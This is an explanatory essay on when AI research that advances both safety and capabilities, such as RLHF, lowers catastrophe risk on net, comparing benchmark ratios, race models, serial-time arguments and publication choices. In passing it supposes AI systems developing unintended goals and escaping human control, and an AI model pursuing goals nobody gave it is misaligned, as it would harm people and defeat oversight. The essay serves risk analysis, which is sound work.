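# When research that advances both AI safety and AI capabilities reduces risk on net

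## Research with two effects, and what "net" means

Some research makes AI systems safer but also makes them more capable, or brings more powerful systems closer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward outputs that people rate highly, is one example, and people still dispute its overall effect. It makes a language model follow its users' wishes more closely, which helps safety because a powerful system pursuing goals nobody gave it could do great harm. It also makes the model a better product, which brings the developer customers and money for the next model. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) argued in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that the two effects overlap because users prefer smarter models, so training on users' preferences can amount to making models smarter.

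Dual-use safety research is research done for safety whose results also raise AI capabilities or speed up their development. The term "dual-use" can mislead here because it has an older meaning, as in nuclear technology, which can by itself produce either electricity or bombs. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* points out that in AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, people often apply the term to anything that advances both alignment and capabilities. Such research can do harm even if nobody misuses it, since the earlier arrival of stronger systems may be enough.

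### Safety, capability and catastrophe

Safety progress is anything that makes a catastrophe less likely at a given level of AI capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika list four kinds of work that contribute to it: robustness (withstanding attacks and unusual situations), monitoring (detecting misuse and hidden behavior), alignment, and systemic safety, which covers the organizations and society around the AI system. Capability progress is improvement in what AI systems can do in general, such as accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning and decision-making. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term "capabilities externality" for capability progress that safety research causes unintentionally. Timelines are estimates of how long it will be until AI reaches a stated level, often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual tasks a human can.

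Writers differ on what counts as a catastrophe. Hendrycks and Mazeika are concerned with anything that would permanently curtail humanity's potential. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of how a regulator might pace AI development, considers only an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Gan's way of calculating the risk is useful well beyond that model. It starts from a hazard, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and a cumulative hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). In a scenario Gan borrows from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, a year and a half of full-speed development carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, so H is about 1.386.

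Suppose, for illustration, that a new training method halves the hazard at every point on that path. H falls to 0.693 and the probability of catastrophe to 50 percent. Suppose the method also makes AI products more attractive, so that stronger systems come into use with less preparation, and that this adds 0.3 to H. The probability is then about 63 percent. The capability effect cancels about half of the benefit, but the probability is still below the original 75 percent. The method's net sign is therefore positive, meaning that it lowers the total probability of catastrophe when every effect is counted. If the capability effect had added more than 0.693 to H, the net sign would have been negative.

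Whether research reduces risk on net depends only on how it affects the chance of catastrophe. A post for Convergence Analysis, a research group, gives the example of a technology that is very slightly risky but would greatly improve people's lives. Slowing it down would reduce risk but could still be a bad idea.

### Does more capability always mean more risk?

People usually worry that capability gains leave less time for safety work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) compares a "capability frontier", which AI research in general pushes outward, with a "safety range", roughly the capabilities that people know how to handle safely. Faster development gives researchers less time with systems at each level before the next arrives. Gan cites a related argument from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who favors slowing capability gains because this could give researchers a year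 or two for alignment, testing and interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model). Stronger systems may also be more dangerous in themselves. Gan assumes that as AI grows more capable, it becomes more likely to develop goals nobody intended and harder to control.

But greater intelligence can also improve safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that smarter models could avoid more failures, and that pretraining, the broad initial training that makes models more accurate, also improves several measures of robustness and monitoring. They conclude that the effect of capability on safety is mixed rather than simply bad.

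Delay also has risks. Gan, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, distinguishes state hazard from step hazard. State hazard comes from the model already in operation and builds up every month that model stays in use. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far capability advances, regardless of how long that takes. Slowing down therefore adds months of state hazard without changing step hazard. The extra months are worthwhile only if safety researchers use them to develop protections.

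*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) took the case for speed further, applying it to technology as a whole. If some risky technology already exists, stagnation is not safe. Faster growth shortens the time a society spends at each dangerous level and makes it richer, hence willing to sacrifice more for safety. A revised version (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) found that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high. This is a good answer to the claim that faster is always riskier, but it gives much less support to any particular AI project. The 2024 result concerns an acceleration that favors no sector, whereas an AI training method speeds up AI. The 2024 version also makes exceptions for extreme policy failures and for cases where acceleration adds to risk directly.

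The effect can also depend on how companies compete. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to AGI. In the model, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on the conditional risk of doom changes sign at a critical market size. Above that size, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them.

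One commenter under *a note about differential technological development* argued that other effects often far outweigh the effect on timelines, such as effects on the attitudes of the people who will build AI. A key variable, in the commenter's view, was the time between understanding the basic shape of AGI and reaching strong superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. The commenter estimated that each doubling of that period might be worth "0.5-1% of the future". A reply objected that the period is probably negative, because people will build superintelligence before they understand what it consists of. Because of such disagreements, two careful people can agree on everything a project does to capabilities and still disagree about whether it raises or lowers risk on net.

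### From the order of technologies to single projects

The debate rests on an idea Bostrom proposed in 2002, differential technological development, which means slowing the implementation of dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He argued that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, somebody will probably develop it even if it is banned. But people can influence how fast various technologies develop and, to some extent, the order in which they arrive. For instance, vaccines and diagnostics should come before biological weapons spread. By the same logic, a development that helps offense and defense equally is neutral for security if we ignore who holds it.

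The physicist Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. He compares them to a house lock, which is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar. His larger complaint is that people often cannot tell whether a technology will reduce danger or add to it. A missile shield looks defensive, but many analysts argued that Ronald Reagan's proposed shield would have made an American first strike more likely. In 2002, Bostrom himself listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, because it would help with other dangers such as nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would classify it that way now. Familiar things like flame-retardant building materials are easy to classify, but differential technological development was meant to deal with the long-run effects of new technologies, which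 are much harder to classify.

Later writers widened the idea and applied it to AI. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, whom the Convergence Analysis post quotes, recommended "differential intellectual progress", which includes philosophical and scientific work as well as technology. For AI, this meant that progress on safety should outpace progress on capabilities, so that safe superhuman AI comes first. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues restated the principle for governments and funders. They divided the relevant technologies into those that increase risk, safety technologies that modify the risky ones, defensive technologies that protect against them from outside, and lower-risk substitutes. A training method that makes a model both more obedient and more useful is hard to place in this scheme, because it makes a risky technology safer and also advances it.

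So researchers began to ask whether individual projects were net beneficial. In 2015, Gooen and Shovelain proposed a test for this in *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects*, which takes into account how much capability-relevant knowledge the research produces along the way ("FAI" stands for friendly AI, an AI with values humans would favor). Hendrycks and Mazeika similarly asked researchers to report each paper's effect on general capabilities next to its improvement in safety. *dual useness is a ratio* argues that it is a mistake to ask whether RLHF is "really" alignment or capabilities, because it is both and what matters is how much of each.

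There are several ways of saying what the right balance is, and they don't always agree:

- Rates of progress. Safety should advance faster than capability.
- Remaining work. A project should contribute to safety and capability in at least the proportion in which the world still needs them, so that a large backlog in safety calls for a high ratio. Gooen and Shovelain use this version.
- Order of arrival. The safety work must be finished before the dangerous capability exists.

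Safety work can advance faster than capability work and still be unfinished when dangerous AI arrives. Suppose safety needs 100 more units of work and dangerous AI needs 20, and each year the world produces 4 units of safety work and 2 of capability work. Safety is advancing twice as fast, but the safety work takes 25 years and dangerous AI arrives in 10. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly concludes that keeping the gap between AI capability and people's ability to control it from widening does not establish safety, because the size of the initial gap also matters.

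### Three separate questions

People discussing dual-use research often confuse three questions: whether a project is net positive, whether it is the best use of a researcher's time, and whether to publish the results. The answer can be yes to one and no to another.

A project's counterfactual effect is the difference between the world with the project and the world without it. The project reduces risk on net if risk is lower with it than without it. Work that someone else would have done a month later has little effect on either safety or capabilities, however impressive the result.

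A project that lowers risk slightly can still be a poor use of a researcher's time if another project open to them would lower it much more. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to weigh how much risk a problem involves, how neglected it is, and how much progress more effort would bring. In response to the claim that safety researchers must advance capabilities to study long-term problems, they say that plenty of neglected safety problems don't require it, and that safety researchers can wait for others to do capabilities research because it is obviously not neglected. *dual useness is a ratio* describes how people lose sight of the alternatives inside AI companies. They join looking for a project with a good balance between safety and capabilities, fail to find one, and settle for a balance just good enough to make a positive story for their acquaintances. Even if the story is true,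 it only shows that the project lowers risk on net, and leaves open whether another project would lower it more.

Whether to publish research is a separate decision from whether to do it, because a result can do good or harm depending on who has it. Gooen and Shovelain count only the capability knowledge that reaches whoever eventually builds AGI. In their view, safety organizations need not avoid a project that produces a lot of capability knowledge, provided they can share it among themselves without it reaching people who are building more powerful AI. The same experiment could then be worth doing but not worth publishing. Their scheme depends heavily on organizations keeping such secrets, which they may not be able to do.

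### Treating safety and capability as two quantities

The formal models simplify by treating safety and capability as two quantities that can each be added up across projects and compared with each other. Later sections test this simplification. Gooen and Shovelain write that their units of friendly-AI research and general-AI research are "not precisely defined but are directly comparable". The models can then represent each project as a pair of numbers and calculate its net effect from them.

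Researchers can measure something like these two effects for narrow purposes. Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted image-recognition models by their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification benchmark, and by their skill at anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike those a model was trained on. More accurate models tended to be better at anomaly detection too. Some methods improved anomaly detection without much change in accuracy, and Hendrycks and Mazeika would credit those with improving the balance between safety and capabilities. But neither axis measures catastrophe risk, so the plot can't show how many points of anomaly detection would make up for one point of accuracy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise says that any numerical gap between AI capability and control needs "fixed, commensurate definitions" of both.

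Gan's model defines its units more carefully. Capability runs from 0, for an AI that fully automates software engineering, to 1, for an AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan measures safety knowledge by the protection it gives, so that adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to the stock halves the hazard at a given capability and pace of development. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms, so Gan's scenario relies on the AI Futures Project's judgments, and its results depend heavily on them. In that scenario, a regulator wants to cap the monthly hazard and delay development by no more than a year, which is possible only if safety research is at least 0.57 times as productive as the judgments imply.

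The model also assigns each unit of a company's computing power to exactly one of three uses: serving customers, capability research or safety research. This suits Gan's question, which is about pacing, but leaves no obvious place for RLHF, where the same computation makes an AI system safer, more capable and easier to sell.

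## Comparing a project's ratio with a benchmark

Once each project is a pair of numbers, its net sign depends on how much safety it adds for each unit of capability. The general condition takes a little calculus. Let s be the total amount of safety research the world has done, c the total amount of capability research, and P(s,c) the probability of a good outcome, meaning that no catastrophe happens. A project adds Δs to the safety total and Δc to the capability total. If both additions are small, the probability changes by about

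P_s × Δs + P_c × Δc

Here P_s is the change in probability from one more unit of safety research, which is normally positive, and P_c is the change from one more unit of capability research, which is usually negative. The project lowers risk on net when the sum is above zero. If the project adds some capability, so that Δc is positive, this happens when

Δs/Δc > −P_c/P_s

A project reduces risk on net if its safety-to-capability ratio exceeds the benchmark ratio. Suppose one more unit of capability research raises risk by 0.02 percentage points and one more unit of safety research lowers it by 0.01. The benchmark is then 2, so a project needs more than two units of safety research for each unit of capability research.

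A project with no effect on capability lowers risk if it adds any safety. If extra capability lowered risk, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner think possible for technology as a whole, P_c would be positive and the benchmark negative, so every project that added to safety would pass.

The choice of units doesn't affect the comparison as long as the project and the benchmark use the same ones. Halving the size of the capability unit, for example, halves both the project's ratio and the benchmark. Gooen and Shovelain assume that safety units and capability units are comparable with each other, but the test only requires that amounts of each kind of research can be added up on their own scale.

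Comparing a project's ratio with the benchmark shows whether the project reduces risk on net, but not by how much. With a benchmark of 2, a project that adds 10 units of safety and 1 of capability does as much good as 8 units of pure safety research. A project that adds 1 unit of safety and no capability has an infinite ratio but does an eighth as much good. Ranking projects by ratio alone would therefore favor small projects that add almost no capability over larger ones that do more good.

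Nobody can observe P, so nobody can measure the benchmark directly. Even *dual useness is a ratio* doesn't give a number for a project's ratio to beat. To get one, people have to assume something about how safety and capability research combine to produce an outcome.

### When only the proportion matters

The simplest assumption is that P depends only on s/c, the ratio of the world's safety research to its capability research. Doubling both would then not change the chance of a good outcome. If P = h(s/c), where h is an increasing function, then P_s = h′/c and P_c = −h′ × s/c², so the benchmark −P_c/P_s equals s/c.

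The benchmark is therefore the world's current ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress. A project raises that ratio only if its own ratio is higher.

The ratio of safety to capability research, s/c, might be what determines the outcome. Suppose AGI arrives when the capability total reaches a level C, and things go well if the safety total is above C/k by then, for some constant k. Nobody knows C or k, but if the world keeps its research in the same proportion until AGI arrives, C cancels out and the outcome is good whenever s/c is greater than 1/k.

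Research often has diminishing returns, with each doubling of effort bringing about the same amount of progress. That is a reason to spread one's beliefs about the required proportion evenly over orders of magnitude, which statisticians call a log-uniform distribution. The required proportion is then as likely to lie between 0.01 and 0.1 as between 0.1 and 1. Under such beliefs, a small project changes the chance of a good outcome in proportion to

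Δs/s − Δc/c

The difference between the percentage that a project adds to the world's safety research and the percentage it adds to the world's capability research explains why a project with a large capability component can still help. If 3 percent of the world's AI research is safety research and 97 percent is capability research, a new project that is a thousandth the size of the total and split evenly between the two adds 1.7 percent to safety research and only 0.05 percent to capability research. If the required proportion could lie anywhere between 0.001 and 1, the project raises the chance of a good outcome by about 0.23 percentage points.

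In that world, a project does harm only if more than 97 percent of its contribution is to capabilities. Few ordinary safety projects come near this, so a typical safety researcher should worry less about avoiding every contribution to capabilities and more about making a large contribution to safety.

There are exceptions, because s and c measure what research contributes, which hours and dollars reflect poorly. A safety researcher might become absorbed in a dangerous approach outside current methods, such as AI that improves itself, and make a single contribution to capabilities larger than everything the project does for safety. Research on AI timelines might uncover what drives AI progress and so encourage others to pursue it. Someone worried about safety might also persuade a government to start a large AI project. Each of these could exceed the 97 percent mark even if the people involved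 spent most of their time on safety.

### Counting the work that remains

In Gooen and Shovelain's model, the world needs F more units of research to build a friendly AI and G more units to build an AGI of any kind. The AGI is friendly only if the world completes the F units first. They call F/G the friendliness ratio and expect it to be well above 1, because they think people are much further from understanding how to make AI friendly than how to make it general.

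For a single project, they use a leakage ratio, which is the amount of AGI research the project produces for each unit of friendly-AI research. This is the inverse of the safety-to-capability ratio. In their model, a project is net beneficial if its leakage ratio is below G/F, or equivalently if its safety-to-capability ratio is above F/G.

In their main example, 2,000 units of friendly-AI (FAI) research and 200 units of AGI research remain, so the benchmark is 10 and the highest acceptable leakage ratio is 0.1. They compare three imaginary projects with this benchmark. For each unit of capability research, a rat simulation produces 6 units of safety research (a leakage ratio of 0.17), a math paper produces 11 (0.09), and technical FAI advocacy produces 14 (0.07). The math paper and the advocacy pass, but the rat simulation fails even though it produces more safety research than capability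 research.

To see why it fails, suppose the rat simulation produces 60 units of safety research and 10 of capability research. That leaves 1,940 units of safety research and 190 of capability research to be done, so the ratio of safety to capability research in the remaining work rises from 10 to 10.2. Later research would need a slightly higher ratio to compensate. If the math paper produces 110 units of safety research and 10 of capability research, 1,890 and 190 units remain, and the ratio falls from 10 to 9.9.

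Equivalently, a project should complete a larger fraction of the remaining safety work than of the remaining capability work. The rat simulation's 60 units of safety are 3 percent of what the world still needs, and its 10 units of capability are 5 percent. The two kinds of units don't have to be comparable, because each fraction is a plain number.

The benchmark can be much higher than 10. If 2,000 units of safety work and 20 units of capability work remain, the benchmark is 100, so a project that produces 20 units of safety for each unit of capability increases risk on net.

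The benchmark can also be much looser. One commenter under the paper thought that making AI friendly might reduce to an AGI problem. Researchers would find a recipe that turns any sufficiently capable learning system into a friendly one, which might take less work than building the system. Finding the recipe would then be F in Gooen and Shovelain's terms. If F were 100 and G were 200, the benchmark would be 0.5 and the rat simulation would pass easily. Another commenter imagined a single key insight that makes friendly AI almost as easy as any AI, while people without it have to build AGI from a huge number of ad hoc tricks. So people who agree about a project's ratio can still reach opposite verdicts, because their estimates of F/G differ by a factor of 20 or more.

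Gooen and Shovelain set up the model and left estimating F and G to later research. Several readers found this unsatisfying. One said the model resembled a video game in which players collect research points, whereas real research depends on particular insights, some of which AGI and friendly AI probably share. The same reader doubted that a model was much use if nobody could quantify its variables. A defender replied that simple models make explicit what people had considered only in ordinary language, and show what to try to measure. That seems like a good reason to write the model down, but it doesn't help a researcher who has to decide this year whether a project passes.

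### Why the two benchmarks disagree

The world's ratio and the ratio of remaining work are easy to confuse because both are ratios of safety to capability. A commenter on Gooen and Shovelain's paper argued for using the world's ratio instead. Someone who doesn't know F/G can still know whether a project's ratio is higher than the world's, and if it is, the project improves the world's ratio.

The commenter's example was a world that will keep producing 2 units of friendly-AI research for every 3 units of AGI research. A project that produces 3 units of friendly-AI research and 4 of AGI research then helps, because 3/4 is more than 2/3. Suppose the world would otherwise produce 200 units of friendly-AI research and 300 of AGI research. The project raises those totals to 203 and 304, and the ratio from 0.6667 to 0.6678. The project changes the outcome only if the ratio needed for friendly AI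 lies between those two figures, which is unlikely, but any such change would be for the better.

The two benchmarks can be far apart. Suppose again that F = 2,000 and G = 200, and that each year the world completes F′ = 100 units of the safety work and G′ = 20 units of the capability work. The safety work will take 20 years and the capability work 10, so the safety work will finish ten years too late.

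Now add a one-off project that produces 8 units of safety and 1 unit of capability. By Gooen and Shovelain's test it fails, since 8 is less than F/G = 10. But look at the dates:

- The safety work finishes 8/100 of a year sooner, or about 29 days.
- AGI arrives 1/20 of a year sooner, or about 18 days.
- Safety is therefore about 11 days less late than before.

A project that adds Δs to safety and Δc to capabilities moves safety forward relative to capabilities by Δs/F′ − Δc/G′ years. This is positive when Δs/Δc is greater than F′/G′, which is 5 here. The project passes the world-ratio test by a wide margin but fails the remaining-work test.

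The benchmark is 5 because one unit of capability research brings AGI forward by a twentieth of a year, during which the world would have done 5 units of safety work. The project's capability component therefore prevents 5 units of safety work, while the project itself supplies 8. As a result, safety work is 997 units short when AGI arrives, instead of 1,000.

The relevant rate is therefore also the future one. If safety's share of research is growing, using the historical average would undervalue the safety work that earlier AGI would cut off, so the benchmark should be higher.

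The remaining-work test gave a different answer because it applies to a single project a ratio that only the world's research as a whole has to meet. Gooen and Shovelain reason that the world's research must meet the friendliness ratio if friendly AI is to come first, and that a project below that ratio leaves a deficit for later research to make up. The first claim is correct. With 2,000 units of safety and 200 units of capability to go, the world does need to average more than 10 units of safety for each unit of capability. But the world in the example averages only 5, with or without the project, so requiring a ratio of 10 from the project makes it responsible for a deficit that other research creates.

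The two benchmarks are equal when F/G = F′/G′, or equivalently when F/F′ = G/G′, which means that the safety work and the capability work take equally long. If safety is behind, F/G is larger than F′/G′ and Gooen and Shovelain's test is too strict for a single project, while if safety is ahead, the test is too lenient. For example, if G were 800, AGI would be 40 years away and the safety work would be finished 20 years earlier. F/G would be 2.5, so a project with 3 units of safety and 1 of capability would pass the test even though it would shorten safety's lead by about a week.

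In either case the project matters very little if the numbers are certain. Being 9.97 years late is no better than being 10 years late if AGI is catastrophic both times. A small project can change the outcome only when the race is nearly tied, and then the two benchmarks are nearly the same. A researcher who thinks F/G is probably 10 and the world's ratio is 5 should therefore not use 10 as the benchmark, because if F/G really is 10, the race is lost with or without the project. The project can make a difference only if the true F/G is close to 5.

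This argument assumes that the researcher knows the world's future ratio but is unsure of the thresholds. If instead the thresholds are known to be 2,000 and 200 and nobody knows what ratio the world will settle into, the race is close only if that ratio ends up near 10. The right benchmark is then 10, and Gooen and Shovelain's test is correct. This second kind of uncertainty seems less realistic, since people can at least count researchers and budgets today, whereas estimates of how much work alignment needs vary enormously.

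### Can average research be harmless?

*Needed* (Kosoy, 2020) calls on alignment researchers to work out shared guidelines for which results to publish. It notes that some results may be good to publish even if they shorten timelines, because they improve the distribution of outcomes. To identify such results, a commenter proposed publishing only those with a better ratio of alignment to capabilities than all future research taken together. The commenter assumed that alignment and capabilities behave like real numbers, that each has a threshold, that the location of these thresholds is very uncertain, and that the result's contribution is small. Research on better computer chips counts as capabilities research, which lowers the ratio for future research as a whole and makes the rule easier to satisfy.

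An odd consequence is that average research is neither good nor bad, however badly things are going. If the world has a 99 percent chance of catastrophe, more research in the usual proportions leaves the chance at 99 percent and only brings the outcome sooner. The commenter accepted this, reasoning that if research creates the problems, another ordinary piece of AI research is no reason to raise or lower the probability of success.

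The "average" used as the benchmark is the ratio of the world's totals, which is very different from the ratio of a typical project. In a world with 3 percent safety research, most projects contain no safety research, so their ratio is zero, which is below the benchmark, and they do harm. A small number of safety projects do enough good to offset that harm, which makes the total neutral. This partly answers an objection many people will have, that if the average participant in AI research is doing harm, doing slightly less harm than average is hardly an achievement.

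The rest of the objection is harder to answer, because the mixture is neutral only if a year has no value beyond the research people do in it, as the model assumes. If time is useful in other ways, say because governments need years to write laws, then bringing AGI forward is harmful in itself. Some safety work also cannot be sped up by adding people. In the example with yearly rates of 100 and 20, the project with 8 units of safety and 1 of capability gained 0.03 years for safety and brought AGI forward by 0.05 years. It stops being worthwhile if each year of earlier arrival does as much harm as putting safety another 0.6 years behind. Research in the world's average proportions does not improve safety's position, so it is harmful on net if earlier arrival does any harm in itself.

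### A laboratory's own later work

The reply to the commenter under Kosoy's post pointed out that the rule treats the decision as a single choice about a single result. Suppose a group produces one result every year. Most of its results have a ratio far above the rest of the world's, but one is barely above it. Under the rule, the group should publish that one too, but it would do better to withhold it.

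For example, suppose the rest of the world produces 100 units of safety and 20 of capability a year, and a very productive laboratory adds 100 units of safety and 5 of capability. One year the laboratory also has an unusual result, which adds 6 units of safety and 1 of capability. The result's ratio of 6 exceeds the rest of the world's ratio of 5, so it passes that benchmark. But together the laboratory and the world produce 200 units of safety and 25 of capability a year, a ratio of 8. The unusual result would therefore bring the end of the safety work forward by 0.03 years but AGI forward by 0.04. This would reduce safety on net, because earlier AGI would leave less time for the laboratory's usual work, which has a ratio of 20.

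The remedy is to include the laboratory's own future research in the benchmark. The reply called this "a somewhat confusing self-reference", since the benchmark and the laboratory's decisions about what to publish then depend on each other. A laboratory that wants the highest possible overall ratio can resolve this circularity by ranking its results from the highest ratio to the lowest and adding them to the world's total in that order, stopping when the next result would not raise the overall ratio. The overall ratio at that point is the benchmark, and every result the laboratory has included has a higher ratio.

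This correction is tiny for most individual researchers, but it matters for a group that does a sizable share of the world's safety research, as even a small group can when the field is small. For a group that does a tenth of all safety work and almost no capability work, the benchmark is about 11 percent higher than the ratio of everyone else's research.

### Needing luck

The same reply described a second problem, which occurs if the world's research follows a random walk, with each year bringing some progress in the average direction plus a good deal of luck. If the average direction leads to failure, success depends on luck, and ordinary progress uses up the time in which luck could change the outcome. Average research is then harmful even if time has no other value.

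We can adapt the running example to test this. The world still produces an average of 5 units of safety for each unit of capability, but the actual amount varies independently from one stretch of research to the next. With 200 units of capability work left before AGI, the expected total of safety work by then is 1,000 units, and the world needs 2,000. If that total is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 500, it must be at least two standard deviations above its mean to reach 2,000, which has a probability of 2.3 percent.

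Now someone adds 100 units of safety work and 20 of capability work at once, in the world's average mix. That leaves 1,900 units of safety work and 180 of capability work. The world can expect to do 900 more units of safety work, so it is still 1,000 short. But with less research left, there is less room for chance variation, and the standard deviation falls to about 474. Safety work must now exceed its expected amount by 2.11 standard deviations, and the chance of success drops to 1.8 percent.

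How much better than average must a project be to avoid this? Let R be the world's average ratio, F′/G′, and let σ measure the luck in each unit of research. The chance of success rises and falls with

z = (R × G − F) / (σ√G)

A small project reduces F by Δs and G by Δc. Setting the resulting change in z to zero gives a break-even value for Δs/Δc of (R + F/G)/2, which is halfway between the world's ratio, R, and the ratio of remaining work, F/G. This benchmark doesn't depend on the amount of luck. In the example it is 7.5, so the project with 8 units of safety and 1 of capability still exceeds it, though by a smaller margin than before. If safety were ahead in the race, the same formula would give a benchmark below the world's ratio, because the side that is ahead benefits from a shorter race.

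The benchmark in the example therefore depends on where the uncertainty lies:

| What is uncertain | Benchmark | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| How much work remains | The world's future ratio | 5 |
| Luck from year to year, around a known average | Halfway between the two ratios | 7.5 |
| The average ratio the world will settle into | The ratio of remaining work | 10 |

In practice, people are unsure about all of these at once, and the answer will lie somewhere in between. When safety is behind, every kind of uncertainty except uncertainty about the thresholds raises the benchmark above the world's ratio.

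An extreme pessimist who believes that only something unforeseen could prevent catastrophe would want to hold back nearly all research, to allow as much time as possible for it to happen. The same person might still want to publish a result that would frighten governments into taking AI seriously. A ratio doesn't capture that effect, because it belongs to neither Δs nor Δc.

### Worlds in which the project matters

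Even when luck plays no part, a further correction applies because a small project can change the outcome only in worlds where the race is close, and those worlds may differ from the most likely one. Perhaps safety research is 3 percent of the total now, and the race is almost certainly lost if it stays there. Most of the close races might then be in futures where the world becomes alarmed and moves far more people into safety research. In those futures, bringing AGI forward cuts off a period of intense safety work, a much greater loss than cutting off a period like the present.

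The right benchmark is therefore the world's ratio averaged over possible futures, weighted by how likely each is to end in a close race. Suppose there are two equally likely futures. In the first, the split stays at 3 percent safety and 97 percent capability, for a ratio of 0.03. In the second, half of all research is safety research, for a ratio of 1, and a close race is ten times as likely as in the first. The weighted benchmark is about 0.91. A project that is 40 percent safety has a ratio of 0.67, which is more than twenty times today's ratio but below the benchmark.

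For dual-use research, this may be the most serious objection to using the world's current ratio, because it can raise the benchmark by a factor of thirty, while including one's own work or allowing for luck would usually have a much smaller effect. It makes little difference for research that barely advances capabilities. For example, a project with 10 units of safety for each unit of capability passes under either future. How much weight the correction deserves depends on whether a late surge of safety research is plausible and would come early enough to produce a close race.

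### Improving a losing position

Some people reject the whole approach because safety research can outpace capability research and still finish too late. Safety findings may also fail to slow capability research if they show only that a certain system would be dangerous to build.

This is true, but it concerns the level of risk, whereas a project's net sign depends on how the project changes that level. A project that raises the chance of a good outcome from 2.0 to 2.1 percent is net positive, even in a world that will probably end badly. The objection is stronger against using the test to plan a whole field. In the running example, the world needs an average ratio of 10 to finish the safety work in time. Each project with a ratio of 8 improves safety's position in the race, but no number of them can raise the world's average above 8, so a strategy made up entirely of such projects will fail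 if F and G really are 2,000 and 200.

Projects with a ratio of 14, like the advocacy project in Gooen and Shovelain's example, could win the race. To reach a tie, they would have to add 350 units of safety research and 25 units of capability research a year, bringing the yearly totals to 450 and 45. The world would then be producing four and a half times as much safety research as it does now. For a funder with enough money to attempt something on that scale, the benchmark is F/G. A single researcher with one project would do better to start from the world's future ratio and adjust it upward.

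## When calendar time is the scarce resource

The benchmarks so far assume that twice as many people can do the same safety research in half the time. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, argued in 2022 that an important part of the work can't be sped up this way. He kept meeting people who said their research was good on net because it advanced alignment more than capabilities. Soares thought most such research did more harm than good, and he gave a toy model in which a project can have an excellent ratio of alignment progress to capabilities progress and still be fatal.

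### The toy model

Suppose aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can divide 900 of these into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. (Soares thought it more realistic to imagine 1,800 people working for ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time, which also comes to 900.) The other 100 person-years form four chunks that each need 25 years of serial time, meaning calendar time for steps that must follow one another. The chunks can proceed side by side, but adding people can't shorten any of them.

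Suppose AGI is 26 years away and the serial work will be ready in year 25, leaving one year to spare. If a project completes all 900 person-years of parallel work but brings AGI two years closer, AGI arrives in year 24, a year before the serial work is ready, and the result is catastrophe.

The project does harm even though it passes Gooen and Shovelain's test by a factor of more than eleven. It completes 90 percent of the remaining safety work and, if capability research proceeds at a steady rate, only about 8 percent of the remaining capability work. But it does harm because the world was never short of the labor it supplied. About 35 people working steadily would have finished the 900 person-years of work within the 26 years, and 180 people could have started as late as year 21 and still finished in time.

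Let T be the number of years until AGI and L the length of the longest chain of dependent safety work still to be done, which project managers would call the critical path. A project that brings AGI forward by δ years and shortens the longest chain by λ years leaves enough time only if

T − δ ≥ L − λ

In the toy model, the four chunks tie for longest. A project that took three years off one of them would leave L at 25, because the other three would still take 25 years each.

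The condition also explains why Soares doubts that a late surge of effort would be enough. He imagines a conscientious capabilities researcher who promises to stop just short of AGI, when alignment researchers will have a real artificial mind to study and far more people will want to study it. Soares expects only a few years to remain after that point, partly because several groups would make the same discoveries at about the same time. In five years, a huge field could do thousands of person-years of parallel work and still complete only a fifth of a chain of sequential steps that takes 25 years.

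### What a week costs

One commenter asked Soares to put numbers on the argument, since almost everything people do affects AI timelines a little. In the toy model, a two-year speed-up leads to total loss, but only because everyone knows both dates exactly. With the same certainty, an eleven-month speed-up would do no harm.

It is uncertain when the serial safety work will end and when AGI will arrive. The margin is the time from the first date to the second, and it is negative if AGI comes first. A speed-up turns success into failure only if the margin was positive and smaller than the speed-up. If the margin is equally likely to lie anywhere from -20 to 20 years, a one-week speed-up has about a 0.05% chance of turning success into failure (1/52 of a year out of 40 years), and a two-year speed-up has a 5% chance.

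The cost depends on how likely a near tie is:

| Belief about the margin | Cost of one week, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Spread evenly over 10 years, centered on a tie | 0.19 |
| Spread evenly over 40 years, centered on a tie | 0.05 |
| Bell curve centered on a tie, standard deviation 10 years | 0.08 |
| Bell curve centered on 20 years too late, standard deviation 10 years | 0.01 |

A wide spread seems right. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that there isn't enough evidence to determine when AI will begin to transform the world, and the length of the safety chain is at least as uncertain. Losing a week does little harm in the last row because a week, like any small project, can change the outcome only in a close race. Having decades left would require timelines longer than Soares's median estimate, but he expects more time in the scenarios where humanity succeeds, which are the ones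 where a lost week might matter.

For a single project, 0.05 points is a small loss that a decent safety benefit could outweigh. But a hundred projects that each speed up AGI by a week would together bring it nearly two years closer, a loss of almost 5 points. A 1 percent chance of a two-year speed-up also carries about the same expected loss as a certain one-week speed-up. Soares made the related point that unconventional research is less likely to shorten timelines but might shorten them by more if it does, because nobody else is about to have the same idea.

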